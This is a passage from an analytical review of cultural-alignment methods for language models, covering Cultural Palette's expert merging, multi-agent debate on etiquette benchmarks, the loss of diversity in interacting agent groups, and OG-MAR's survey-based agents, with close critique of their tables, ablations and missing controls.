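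| Question and most common answer | Share in the survey | Cultural Palette's probability | Cultural Palette's score | Score for equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya: lack of jobs is a very big problem | 93% | 83% | 87 | 46 |
| Russia: men and women have about the same influence over household finances | 53% | 72% | 86 | 74 |
| New Zealand: the World Health Organization handled the coronavirus somewhat well | 60% | 82% | 71 | 67 |

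On the Kenyan question, where nearly everyone agrees, the system scores far above the flat guess. On the New Zealand question it scores only four points higher, even though it picked the right answer and the flat guess contains no information. It lost points mostly because it was too confident. 20 per cent of New Zealanders said "somewhat bad", and the system gave that option less than 1 per cent. The researchers chose all three examples as successes, so little can be inferred from them about the average score. They do show that a guess based on almost no information about a country can score around 70.

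The paper's appendix also reports Pearson correlations with the survey answers for Cultural Palette and Modular Pluralism. A correlation is high when the system gives more probability to the options that more people chose, and spreading probability evenly does not raise it. In one comparison, the correlation is 0.555 for Cultural Palette and −0.044 for Modular Pluralism. Yuan and colleagues single out Ethiopia, India and Kenya as countries where their system does notably better and where Modular Pluralism's correlation is often low or close to zero. Yet Modular Pluralism's alignment scores for those three countries range from 62 to 74, which supports the concern that a system can get a respectable alignment score with little local knowledge.

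I would expect a system that only flattened its answers to fail the correlation test, so Cultural Palette's result on that test is probably the best evidence that it adds information about what people think.

The 18-country test is weaker evidence for separate experts, because it leaves out the jointly trained model, the prompted model and the single expert. A correlation of 0.555 accounts for only about 31 per cent of the variation in the survey answers.

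### Which countries gain?

Cultural Palette beats every baseline in 14 of the 18 countries on each model, but the four exceptions differ between models. On Llama, Modular Pluralism does better in Brazil and Australia, routing to one expert does better in Nigeria (78.76 against 77.07), and both do better in the Netherlands. On Qwen, routing does better in Britain and Ethiopia, and Modular Pluralism does better in the Netherlands and Zimbabwe. Cultural Palette comes first on both models in 11 countries. Some of its leads are tiny, such as 0.02 points in Britain and Zimbabwe on Llama and 0.01 in Ukraine on Qwen.

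The gain also depends heavily on the base model. The table below gives Cultural Palette's lead over Modular Pluralism, in points, for the countries where it is most revealing.

| Country | Lead on Llama | Lead on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 7.04 | 4.19 |
| Kenya | 4.49 | 7.07 |
| Ethiopia | 3.60 | 8.26 |
| Zimbabwe | 0.02 | −1.27 |
| Ukraine | 6.00 | 0.01 |
| New Zealand | 0.93 | 10.48 |
| Australia | −0.28 | 17.27 |

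Australia and New Zealand account for more than a third of the total lead on Qwen, mainly because Modular Pluralism scored very low there (57.58 and 59.09). They account for almost none of the lead on Llama. If the Oceanian expert's knowledge were responsible, we would expect some gain for Australia on both models. The African results are more consistent, with sizeable leads in three of the four countries on both models. Kenya is the only one of the three where the system also beats routing to one expert on both models.

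Comparing countries with one another is riskier than comparing methods within a country. The plain Llama model scores 67.81 for the United States, 67.54 for Kenya and 67.31 for Ethiopia, but only 59.21 for Britain and 55.68 for New Zealand. These scores don't fit the Western lean that other studies found. One possible reason is that the questions were not the same in every country. Another is that an overconfident model scores better where most people agree, whatever they agree on.

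The 18 countries leave out some of the hardest cases. None is in the Middle East or North Africa, although Jordan and Libya were furthest from GPT-4o on the cultural map. Yuan and colleagues do report the countries where their system loses. By contrast, *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* reports GlobalOpinionQA results for only four countries, and omits New Zealand and Israel because baselines had already beaten its method there.

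### The copied row

The Qwen row for joint fine-tuning matches the Llama row for prompting to the second decimal place in all 18 countries. Two methods on two different models would not produce that by chance, so one row is almost certainly a copying mistake. The table doesn't show which row is the original, so the Qwen results can't support any comparison with joint fine-tuning, and the Llama score for prompting is slightly in doubt too. The paper's listing shows revisions in February and July 2025 but no note of a correction.

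This matters because joint fine-tuning is the main alternative to building experts. The only remaining comparison is on Llama, where Cultural Palette leads by 8.53 points. However, it uses a much larger model and seven generations per answer, while the ordinary fine-tuned model needs only one generation.

### What each part contributes

Yuan and colleagues also ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time to see how much worse it got. The parts were the merge, the five continental drafts, and the step in which the meta-agent condenses the drafts before choosing an answer.

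| Version | Llama | Loss | Qwen | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 75.90 | – | 73.64 | – |
| Without condensing | 75.18 | 0.72 | 71.69 | 1.95 |
| Without the drafts | 71.85 | 4.05 | 66.75 | 6.89 |
| Without the merge | 70.60 | 5.30 | 67.29 | 6.35 |

The condensing step adds the least, and on Qwen the system scores higher without it in four countries, including Zimbabwe (74.24 versus 69.25). The merge matters more than the drafts on Llama but slightly less on Qwen.

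But on Qwen, whether removing the drafts or removing the merge lowers the score more depends on two countries. Without the drafts, Britain falls from 69.77 to 49.30 and Zimbabwe from 69.25 to 46.48, both far below the plain model. Across the other countries, removing the drafts lowers the score by an average of 5.05 points and removing the merge lowers it by 6.49. Britain and Zimbabwe also have by far the largest falls without the drafts on Llama (14.25 and 14.73 points). It would be strange for these two countries to need continental advice so much more than the others, so something about their questions or the way the system reads its answers may be responsible. India scores higher without the drafts on both models.

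The paper's discussion of the ablations does not match its table. The discussion gives the loss for Asia without the merge as 0.75 points on Llama (76.16 to 75.41), but in the table the average for the four Asian countries falls to 71.28, a loss of 4.88. Several of the quoted figures belong to other rows. The 75.41 is the full system's average for Africa, and the figures given for America and Europe without the drafts (75.93 and 74.96) are Modular Pluralism's averages. The table is the better guide because its country scores match its printed averages, but with this many errors in the paper, the experiments need an independent rerun.

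If the table is right, the merge and the drafts depend on each other. Without either one, the system does worse than both Modular Pluralism and routing to one expert, on both models. The losses from the two removals can't be read as shares of the total gain, because on Qwen they add up to 15.19 points, while the full system beats the plain model by 12.46.

The contribution of the experts' training data is harder to isolate, because no ablation removes it. The data affects both the drafts and the merged weights, so removing either one leaves its effect on the other. The nearest comparison is joint fine-tuning on Llama, which scored only 0.94 points more than prompting. If the jointly trained model was trained on the same GPT-4o answers, the data did little by itself, and most of the gain must come from how the system divides and recombines the data, or from the extra computation.

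### The missing controls

The most useful addition would be a jointly trained model allowed the same number of generations. It could write five drafts, one from each continent's perspective, condense them and then choose an answer. If it scored close to 75.90, the separate experts would be unnecessary. Having the plain Llama model write the five drafts would test whether the training data helps. The plain model might do well, because Shetty and colleagues found that role-playing copies of Mistral-7B covered about as many values as community models trained from it.

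The experts have to differ for the merge to help, but they may not have to differ by continent. Merging five identical copies of a model gives exactly the original model's output, because the gate's weights add up to 1, so extra size alone cannot explain the gain. Combining several slightly different models often makes predictions less extreme, which would raise the score here regardless of culture. A control that merges five experts trained on random fifths of the pooled data would show how much of the gain comes from this effect. TIES and Model Stock would also be useful comparisons, but they appear only in the first test.

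*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) includes a baseline that controls for extra computation. The proposed method runs Qwen2.5-7B as four personas and combines the results. The baseline averages the probabilities from the same four runs, so the method can't score higher just by calling the model more often. The comparison is still imperfect because only the method receives prior information about the country. According to the paper, its scores are not comparable with those from other GlobalOpinionQA tests, which use different questions and build the model's answer differently. They therefore can't be used to check Cultural Palette's scores.

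Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o all date from 2024, and no replication of Cultural Palette on newer models appears to have been published. The closest evidence is from Wu, Chen and colleagues, who found that a rival method, Modular Pluralism, still beat a prompt naming the country on Qwen3-14B. A newer model could narrow Cultural Palette's lead by already knowing more about each country, or widen it by writing better drafts and using them better. The existing results give little indication of which is more likely, since even Llama and Qwen responded very differently to a simple prompt, gaining 2.67 and 0.40 points respectively.

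## Models debating social norms, and whether groups of agents stay diverse

The five experts in *Cultural Palette* send their drafts to a merged model without replying to one another. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) instead had two small language models respond to each other. Each model judged whether someone's behaviour was acceptable in a given country, commented on the other's answer and then answered again. Neither model represented a country. Ki and colleagues hoped that models from different developers would have different knowledge and could correct each other.

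### A test of manners

The questions came from NormAd-ETI, a benchmark of short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In *NormAd*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) based it on the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource that draws on interviews with members of each community. They had GPT-4 Turbo turn the customs into stories that don't name the country, each with a one-sentence rule. After filtering, 2,633 stories remained, about eating, visiting, gifts and basic manners. The right answer is "yes" if the behaviour follows the rule, "no" if it breaks it and "neither" if the rule is irrelevant to the story. A model that always answers "yes" scores 35.8 per cent.

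A model given only the story and the country's name has to know the custom. Adding the rule makes the test closer to reading comprehension. Two Indian graduate students who saw the rules got 95.6 per cent of 480 stories right, though they are very unlikely to have known the etiquette of every region in the sample. Ki and colleagues supplied the rule in all their debates.

A story about a dinner in Taiwan shows how a debate works. Emily stays seated and keeps eating while her friend's parents eat standing up. The rule supplied with the story is about punctuality, so the right answer is "neither". Llama-3 and Yi-1.5 first answered separately, and both said "no". Llama-3 cited a Taiwanese custom of standing while eating, which it seems to have made up. Yi-1.5 pointed out that the rule was irrelevant but said "no" anyway. Each model then read the other's answer and wrote a short comment. Llama-3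 agreed that the rule was irrelevant, and Yi-1.5 agreed that Emily had been impolite by Taiwanese standards. Finally, each read the exchange and answered again, and both said "neither".

The debate produced the right answer, but one model also picked up a false claim about Taiwan from the other, which the score does not reflect. Debate can also make models abandon a correct answer. In a story set in India, Emily declines a cup of tea, although the rule is to accept what a host offers. Both models correctly answered "no" at first. Then one commented that declining tea could be a personal preference, and both changed to wrong answers.

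If the two final answers differ, a third model, Gemma-2 27B, reads the debate and decides. Its instructions tell it to rely only on the debate, but its prompt also contains the story and the rule.

### Where the improvement comes from

Ki and colleagues tested seven models, each with seven to nine billion weights, which can form 21 pairs. The table shows each model's accuracy (in per cent) when it works alone. In self-reflection, a model comments on its own answer and then answers again.

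| Model | Without the rule | With the rule | With the rule and self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 49.5 | 63.7 | 65.7 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 50.7 | 68.9 | 72.5 |
| EXAONE-3 | 42.8 | 63.5 | 64.3 |
| Yi-1.5 | 51.0 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| InternLM-2.5 | 47.0 | 67.8 | 70.7 |
| Aya-23 | 49.4 | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| SeaLLM-3 | 49.5 | 68.1 | 69.3 |
| Gemma-2 27B (the judge) | 55.8 | 79.2 | 80.1 |

Supplying the rule raised the average of the seven small models from 48.6 to 66.9 per cent. Debate, including the judge's decisions, then raised it to 76.3. The rule accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement, which limits how far the result applies to a real chatbot, because users don't supply the relevant custom with their questions.

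The exchange of comments and the judge each contribute roughly half of the other 9.4 points. When Ki and colleagues settled disagreements by picking one of the debaters at random, the average was 71.8. A judge that always sided with the correct debater, if there was one, would have reached 79.8.

Much of the gain from the exchange may come from looking at the rule again, which doesn't require a second model. Ki and colleagues found that Llama-3 and Gemma-2 9B averaged 71.0 per cent after two rounds of self-reflection, which take about as long as a debate. After debating each other, their own final answers averaged 71.6 per cent, though this is only one pair of models. Longer debates didn't help the pair, whose judged accuracy was 79.7 per cent after one round and 79.5 per cent after five.

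The paper also reports a much larger effect, a rise in the share of cases in which both debaters are right from 29.5 per cent before the exchange to 63.7 per cent after it. But some of this rise only makes up for unusually poor first answers. The paper's counts imply that at most 57.5 per cent of those answers were right, whereas the same models averaged 66.9 per cent when they had to give only a one-word answer.

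Theorists disagree about whether debate should help. *Debate or Vote* (2025) assumes that each agent counts its neighbours' answers and updates its beliefs to match. The agents' expected accuracy then stays the same from round to round, so any gain has to come from voting. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this with an analysis by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat the initial majority under certain conditions. Debate might do so by letting agents share reasons, which carry more information than votes. In the Taiwan story, for example, Yi-1.5 told Llama-3 that the rule was irrelevant.

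### Do the small models match a large one?

The judged answer was more accurate than either model working alone in 20 of the 21 pairs, all except Yi-1.5 with Aya-23. Ki and colleagues conclude that debate lets small models perform comparably to the much larger Gemma-2 27B, but Gemma-2 27B is also the judge. It scores 79.2 per cent on its own, and debate reached that level in only two pairs. On average, then, asking the judge directly works better than having it judge a debate between two smaller models. It also seems to be faster, since by the paper's timings Gemma-2 27B went through all the stories in under two hours, while a debate took more than three, plus 28 minutes for the judge.

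Ki and colleagues reply that debate does more than exploit the judge's strength, because the judged answer beat both debaters' own final answers in only 11 of the 21 pairs (13 according to the figures in their table). But this compares the judge with the better debater, who can't be identified without the answer key. The judge was more accurate than a random choice between the debaters in every pair. By the paper's counts, the debaters still disagreed in about 19 per cent of cases, and the judge was right in about two-thirds of those.

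Answers that the judge did not decide are better evidence for the claim. SeaLLM-3's own answers scored 79.5 per cent after it debated EXAONE-3. A small model can therefore match the 27B model on this test, but this is one of the best of several dozen results, and the average debater scored only about 71.7 per cent.

A single small model may do just as well without debate. Ki and colleagues give Mistral-7B's 40.7 per cent as the previous best result on the benchmark with the rule supplied. Rao and colleagues report 81.8 per cent for the same model in the same setting, higher than any debate result. The two teams may have used different prompts, so someone would need to rerun Mistral-7B under the debate paper's conditions.

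In a second version of the experiment, each model could choose between commenting on the other's answer and reflecting on its own. The average fell slightly, to 75.6 per cent. The models' choices hardly depended on the story. Whatever its partner, SeaLLM-3 chose to reflect on at most eight of the 2,633 stories, and Aya-23 on at least 2,596. This version also relied more on the judge. When InternLM-2.5 was paired with Gemma-2 9B, InternLM-2.5's own final accuracy dropped to 28.3 per cent, worse than always answering "yes", but the judged accuracy was 77.7 per cent.

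### Did every region benefit?

Ki and colleagues grouped the countries by the zones of the Inglehart–Welzel map and divided each zone's accuracy by the English-speaking zone's, which was usually the highest. A ratio of 1 means the two zones had equal accuracy.

| Method | African-Islamic zone | Orthodox Europe | Average of eight zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no rule | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.905 |
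| One model, with the rule | 0.937 | 0.931 | 0.960 |
| Self-reflection | 0.949 | 0.948 | 0.969 |
| Debate | 0.952 | 0.950 | 0.972 |
| Gemma-2 27B alone, with the rule | 0.949 | 0.928 | 0.964 |

Debate has the highest average of these methods, but the rule again accounted for most of the improvement. The differences between the last four rows are too small to mean much when each country has only 30 to 40 stories. The best pair for parity, Gemma-2 9B with Aya-23, averaged 0.994, partly because West and South Asia (1.021) offset Orthodox Europe (0.959).

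In the Confucian zone, both debaters were right in 65.9 per cent of cases and both were wrong in 19.1 per cent. The paper's text also incorrectly presents the 19.1 per cent as the zone's share of correct final decisions, and as the lowest of any zone.

### When agreement is the wrong goal

Before running the debates, Ki and colleagues estimated the highest accuracy a pair could reach by counting a story as solved if either model, working alone, got it right. The average across pairs was 81.9 per cent, and the best pair, EXAONE-3 and Aya-23, reached 91.6. They take this as a sign that the models' abilities are complementary, but a second set of answers raises this figure even if it contains no new knowledge. If two models with the same individual accuracies made unrelated mistakes, at least one would be right about 89 per cent of the time. The actual average was lower because the models tended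 to fail on the same stories.

After the debates, at least one of the two models was right in 79.8 per cent of cases, slightly fewer than the 81.9 per cent when they worked separately, so debating sometimes left neither with the right answer. On a test of etiquette, this small loss matters less than the gain in the average debater's accuracy.

Each etiquette question in NormAd-ETI has one right answer, so two models that both reach it have succeeded. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Cultural Atlas records only the dominant customs of each country, so the scoring doesn't account for an Indian host who doesn't mind a guest refusing tea. On questions about freedom or equality, though, if a Nigerian agent and a Turkish agent start with different answers and end with the same one, the group no longer represents a real disagreement, and an accuracy score doesn't measure that loss.

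### Measuring the diversity of a group

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, proposed a measure for this purpose. They assign each agent a country, ask all the agents the same survey questions and measure how far apart their answers are. If $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the positions of the options that two agents chose on question $k$, and $\Delta_k$ is the largest possible difference on that question, then

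$$\text{Div}(x,y)=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_k (x_k-y_k)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_k \Delta_k^2}}$$

Suppose two questions have four options each. One agent chooses options 1 and 4, and the other chooses 2 and 2. Their answers differ by 1 and 2, so the numerator is √5. The largest possible differences are 3 and 3, so the denominator is √18. The result is 0.53, or 53 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100.

The group's pairwise diversity is the average distance over all pairs of agents. Xu and colleagues also report structural diversity, which averages only the distances in the shortest set of links that connects every agent. If the distances between three agents are 10, 30 and 35, pairwise diversity is 25 and structural diversity is 20, the average of 10 and 30. Structural diversity is lower when several agents cluster together, even if the clusters are far apart.

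In the main experiment, five agents answered 223 World Values Survey questions as respondents from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. The prompt named the country and asked for answers based on its typical values. Xu and colleagues repeated this with 18 language models, using one model for all five agents each time. The human benchmark was each country's most common answer to each question.

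| Model behind all five agents | Released | Pairwise diversity | Structural diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 36.12 | 29.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 34.98 | 29.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 31.43 | 25.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 28.44 | 22.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 25.06 | 19.54 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 20.44 | 16.19 |
| Most common human answers | – | 44.07 | 39.37 |

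All 18 groups were less diverse than the human benchmark, and newer models were not consistently better. Some of the groups' diversity was random noise. When Xu and colleagues made all five agents Chinese, pairwise diversity should have been zero, but it ranged from 4.57 to 15.21 in the nine models they checked. This noise probably exaggerates the real differences only a little, because independent noise adds to squared distances. For example, a noise level of 10 would turn a true diversity of about 28 into a score of 30.

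A more serious limitation of the human benchmark is that it uses only each country's most common answer. Like accuracy scores, it therefore ignores how divided each country is. On the freedom-or-equality question, Türkiye would count as the exact opposite of the United States, even though a large minority in Türkiye chose freedom. This can make countries look further apart than their people are. Five agents could also score a perfect 44.07 without expressing any country's minority view.

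### Diverse and accurate are different things

Xu and colleagues also scored alignment as one minus the same kind of distance, measured between an agent's answers and the most common answers in its own country. Across the 18 groups, alignment and pairwise diversity were almost uncorrelated (−0.12). With so few groups, the interval is wide (−0.56 to 0.37), so a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible.

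A group of agents can score very differently on diversity and alignment. For example, one country's usual answer to a five-point question might be 1 and another's 5. If both agents answer 3, each is half right and the group has no diversity. If each agent gives the other country's answer, diversity is at its maximum and alignment is zero. A diversity score is therefore useful only alongside an alignment score. Grok-3 was closer to the first case, with good alignment and a diversity of 25.18. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most diverse model, was less well aligned.

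Using different models for different countries helped somewhat. Xu and colleagues scored all 1.89 million ways of assigning the 18 models to the five countries. The most diverse combination scored 1.65 points higher than the best single model but still well below the human benchmark. Another combination beat a comparable single model by 3.18 points on diversity and 1.21 on alignment. Picking the best of so many combinations favours those that scored well by chance, so the gains need checking on questions that weren't used to choose them.

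Choosing different countries did not close the gap with people either. With three recent models, Xu and colleagues tried all 11,628 groups of five countries from a list of 19, and the most diverse groups scored between 29.2 and 35.5. The gap grew as they added more agents.

Xu and colleagues had agents allocate a public budget to see whether diversity affects decisions. Each agent chose four of 13 projects, such as green energy or safety cameras, and repeated the choice 20 times. The group with the highest survey diversity spread its support over more projects than the group with the lowest. However, the two groups contained different countries, and the researchers accept that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of diversity.

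### What happens when the agents interact

In all these tests, the agents answered separately. Xu and colleagues then showed each agent the other four agents' answers, labelled by culture but without reasons, and asked the question again. Diversity fell in every group tested, by 1.27 points on average after one round, and no group returned to its starting level within five rounds. Social identity theory, from psychology, suggests that people can do the opposite and hold more firmly to their own group's views after contact with outsiders. Alignment usually rose slightly, so checking alignment alone would have shown an improvement.

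This loss is small compared with the existing gap of at least eight points between the models and the human benchmark, so most of the sameness in this experiment was present before any agent saw another's answer.

Longer discussions can reduce diversity more. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026), groups of 25 agents discussed four contested topics for ten rounds. The agents had different roles and starting opinions, and all ran on one of three small open models. Each group had a control, in which the same agents reread only their own earlier replies. The groups ended with a narrower spread of opinion than their controls in 98 of 108 runs. In 53 runs, every agent with an opinion ended on the same side, so the groups had not simply converged on a middle position.

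In the controls, agents working alone also lost 44 per cent of their variance on average. Without these controls, that loss would have looked like an effect of the discussion. Xu and colleagues had no such control, so some of their 1.27 points may come from asking the question again with a different prompt.

Groups of agents do not always converge completely. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), agents repeatedly tried to settle on shared conventions. The typical run had three or fewer conventions left within about 200 rounds, but only a minority of runs reached a single convention.

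Instructions to the agents slowed the loss of diversity but did not prevent it. Fadel and colleagues tried three strategies, all of which mostly delayed the collapse by about one round. The most effective one hid the speakers' names, merged near-identical arguments, and accepted a change of opinion only if it occurred whichever order the arguments came in.

A safer design would record every agent's answer before any exchange and keep those answers as the group's range of views. Modular Pluralism's averaging mode already keeps answers separate in this way. Debate could then be limited to questions with a checkable answer, such as what a country's etiquette requires. Many real questions combine a checkable question about norms with a question about values. For example, a guest in India may need to know whether the host expects them to accept tea, and also decide whether to go along with that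 expectation. A useful next experiment would ask the same pairs of models both kinds of question, and measure accuracy on norms and diversity on values before and after debate.

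## Agents built from survey respondents

Xu and colleagues gave each of their agents only the name of a country. In *Toward Culturally Aligned LLMs through Ontology-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026) instead based each agent on one person who took part in the World Values Survey. Their system, OG-MAR, uses background details such as age, sex, country and family to predict how a person would answer a survey question, without being given any of that person's opinions. It finds five survey respondents whose backgrounds are similar to that person's, has a language model answer as each of them, and then has the model choose among their answers.

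### Turning questionnaires into agents

The survey suits this purpose because it separates values from background. According to Zhao and colleagues, its value questions fall into 12 categories, such as religious values and perceptions of security, and another 31 questions cover background, such as age, income and religion. OG-MAR uses the background answers to find similar people and the value answers to describe what those people think. A language model condenses each respondent's answers into notes of about 50 tokens per topic, such as "Believes hard work typically leads to success". Each prompt covers one category, so processing all 94,728 respondents would take about 1.1 million generations, but this would only need to be done once.

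The agents also receive a few general statements about how values affect one another. These come from an ontology, a formal list of concepts and the relations between them. It contains the 12 survey categories, 64 narrower topics and 150 relations. One relation is that religious exclusivism "severely undermines" tolerance of outsiders.

Seo and colleagues used competency questions, which are questions an ontology is designed to answer, to find the relations. Each question asked how the topics in one category influence those in another, such as how perceptions of corruption influence social trust. A language model was given the question, the list of topics and one respondent's answers, and proposed relations. Two groups of reviewers, each with one Ph.D. researcher in social science and two or three undergraduates, then selected the plausible relations and dropped any they could not agree on.

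The resulting map is the same for every country, although how values relate to each other differs between societies. Some relations are also hard to interpret. According to one, "Immigration Effects Perception" significantly reduces trust in people generally, but the topic covers both favourable and unfavourable perceptions.

### One question, five people

One of the paper's examples concerns a 58-year-old Han Chinese woman with a rural household registration and a question about the main purpose of marriage. The options are personal happiness, having and raising children, mutual economic support, being cared for in old age, and "other".

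A small classifier first assigns the question to survey categories, which the system uses to fetch relevant notes and relations. One relation it fetched here was that the importance of religion reinforces a sense of family duty. The system then retrieved five respondents and created an agent from each. Each agent must answer from its own notes, cite at least two facts about its background and write at least 250 words of reasoning.

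| Respondent behind the agent | Agent's answer |
|---|---|
| Woman, 58, China, two children | Having and raising children |
| Woman, 59, China, four children | Having and raising children |
| Woman, 54, China, three children | Having and raising children |
| Man, 58, Canada | Care in old age |
| Woman, 77, Brazil | Care in old age |

The judging agent chose "having and raising children", citing the mothers' arguments about family and social expectations. The example doesn't include the woman's real answer, so readers can't tell whether the prediction was right.

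One of the agents consulted about a Chinese woman's view of marriage was based on a Canadian man, which is an odd choice. In another example, about whether a European man would object to Jewish neighbours, the agents came from the United States, Peru, Tajikistan and the Netherlands. Real survey answers are better evidence than stereotypes about a continent, but the respondents have to be relevant to the question.

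People with closely matching demographics may still hold different values. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) calls demographic traits only indirect proxies for values, and reports better predictions from personas built directly on survey-derived values. OG-MAR has survey-derived values for the people it retrieves, but not for the person it predicts.

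Seo and colleagues say that the agents' written reasoning improves transparency. Nine raters with backgrounds in social science, data science and AI gave the reasoning average scores between 3.64 and 3.88 out of 5, but they rated no other system for comparison. The reasoning also does not always explain the answer. The Tajik agent wrote that strong national identity and religious exclusivism reduced its tolerance of outsiders, then gave the tolerant answer about Jewish neighbours.

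### Scores on six other surveys

For the main test, Seo and colleagues used clustering to pick 2,000 people from six regional surveys. The last column below shows how many percentage points OG-MAR gained over a plain prompt, averaged over four base models.

| Survey | People | Questions | Gain over a plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Values Study | 545 | 104 | 7.0 |
| Afrobarometer (Africa) | 441 | 61 | 4.6 |
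| Pew's India survey | 275 | 29 | 8.0 |
| Chinese General Social Survey | 74 | 20 | 17.9 |
| General Social Survey (United States) | 75 | 15 | 3.6 |
| AmericasBarometer (Latin America) | 590 | 3 | 9.5 |

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match each person's own answer. Most questions were reduced to two options, with longer scales split at the midpoint. The next table gives the average accuracy over the six surveys, in per cent.

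| Method | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Qwen 2.5 | EXAONE 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 56.4 | 56.0 | 49.9 | 47.4 |
| Cultural role in the prompt | 57.2 | 56.9 | 51.7 | 47.5 |
| Majority vote over repeated answers | 54.8 | 54.1 | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| Debate | 57.8 | 57.0 | 51.3 | 55.8 |
| ValuesRAG | 59.6 | 57.3 | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| One model with the same five profiles | 59.9 | 60.2 | 53.1 | 56.3 |
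| OG-MAR | 60.1 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 63.2 |

*ValuesRAG* (2025) is an earlier system that also retrieves value summaries of similar respondents but gives them to a single model, without the ontology. Its average for EXAONE is recalculated from the six survey scores because the printed 56.3 doesn't match them. The second-to-last row comes from an ablation discussed in the next part.

Excluding that row, OG-MAR has the highest average on every model and the highest score in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and survey. It fell furthest behind in India with Qwen, where it scored 66.0 per cent and a plain prompt scored 72.2 per cent.

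But the absolute scores are low. On a question with two possible answers, random guessing is right half the time, and a baseline that always gives the majority answer can do much better. Seo and colleagues did not include that baseline, so it is unclear whether a score of 63 per cent reflects any insight into individuals.

The large gain on the Chinese survey also needs careful interpretation, because Qwen and EXAONE scored only 27.0 and 28.9 per cent on it with a plain prompt. This suggests a problem besides a lack of cultural knowledge. Debate, which uses no survey data, raised EXAONE's score to 56.2 per cent.

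### Do five agents beat one model with five profiles?

The most useful ablation tests whether the survey data alone can account for OG-MAR's scores. It gives one model the same five people's background details, value notes and relations, and asks it for the answer directly. The full OG-MAR system scored higher than this single model by 0.2 points with GPT-4o mini, 2.9 with Gemini, 3.9 with Qwen and 6.9 with EXAONE.

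Having separate agents seems to help on three of the models, but the gain is uneven. For those three, between about half and three-fifths of the gain comes from the Chinese survey, which covers 74 people and 20 questions. On the American survey, the single model did better with all four base models, by 4.5 to 8.1 points. For GPT-4o mini, the separate agents' tiny overall lead depends on the three Latin American questions, which count as much in the average as the 104 European ones. Without the Latin American questions, the single model leads by 61.0 to 59.6. The gain from separate agents was larger for base models that did worse with a plain prompt. With only four models, that could be chance, but it gives some reason to doubt that a stronger model would benefit much.

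The ontology seems to contribute even less. No ablation removes it completely, since the researchers varied the number of retrieved relations from one to nine but never tried zero. The closest comparison is between ValuesRAG and the single model that receives both profiles and relations. The version with relations scored 2.9 points higher on Gemini and within 0.3 points of ValuesRAG on the other models. The prompts differ in other ways too, so this estimate is rough, but it gives little support to the idea that the ontology drives the results.

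Another ablation replaced the five agents with one that inferred a single value profile for the target person. The single agent scored 0.9 points higher than OG-MAR with GPT-4o mini and 3.2 to 9.9 points lower with the other models. With Qwen and EXAONE, it scored about 34 per cent on the European survey, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing on two-way questions. Part of the difference may therefore come from a fault in the single-agent version rather than the benefit of separate agents.

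Seo and colleagues did not include a control with five randomly chosen respondents from the target's own country. If those respondents did as well as the five "similar" ones, matching people by age and family would be unnecessary. Accuracy did fall by 2 to 7 points when the system retrieved ten people instead of five, but that could mean either that the extra people were less relevant or just that the judge had trouble with ten long arguments. Seo and colleagues also chose five by comparing scores on the same six surveys used for testing, which probably inflates the final result a little.

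Running separate agents takes a lot of computation because each answer requires six generations instead of one, and the agents must write at least 1,250 words of reasoning in total. Of the six methods whose token use the paper compared, OG-MAR used the most.

### Had the agents already answered the test questions?

The European test partly overlaps with the survey behind the agents. According to the European Values Study's *Joint EVS/WVS*, the two survey organizations agreed to collect data together from 2017 and share a "Common Core" of questions. Ten countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Ukraine, took part in both surveys. A retrieved Dutch respondent may therefore have answered the same question that the system must answer for another Dutch person. The system still isn't given that person's own answer, but predicting it this way is much easier than applying someone's values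 to a new question.

The overlap does not seem to explain OG-MAR's success. If it did, the gain over plain prompting should be unusually large in Europe, but it was smaller there than in China, India or Latin America. ValuesRAG and the single model with profiles had access to the same survey answers, so the overlap can't easily explain OG-MAR's lead over them.

The topic classifier ranked the right category first for 95.8 per cent of held-out World Values Survey questions, but for only 43.2 per cent of the European ones. That would be surprising if most of the European questions had the same wording as the World Values Survey's. It is weak evidence that the wording differs, because some test items are shortened, such as "Don't like as neighbours: Jews?", and the classifier might miss a familiar question in that form. Separate scores for shared and unshared questions would settle the matter.

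On the Chinese survey, the classifier's top three categories did not include the right one a third of the time, so some agents probably received notes on the wrong subject.

### Sending a question to a few national experts

*Whispers of Many Shores* (2025) also uses the World Values Survey, but for test questions and part of each user's profile. Its experts are personas for 20 countries, all running on IBM's Granite 3.3 model. The abstract describes tuning "soft prompts", vectors that steer a model without changing its weights, but according to the discussion section the researchers relied on ordinary prompt engineering. The Vietnamese expert therefore seems to be based on Granite's training data rather than on Vietnamese respondents' answers.

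One agent first judges how culturally sensitive the user's request is, and another lists the sensitive topics, such as gender roles or religious dress. A planner combines the topics with the user's profile. The system represents both as vectors and takes a weighted average:

$$z=\frac{\lambda_1\bar t+\lambda_2u}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}$$

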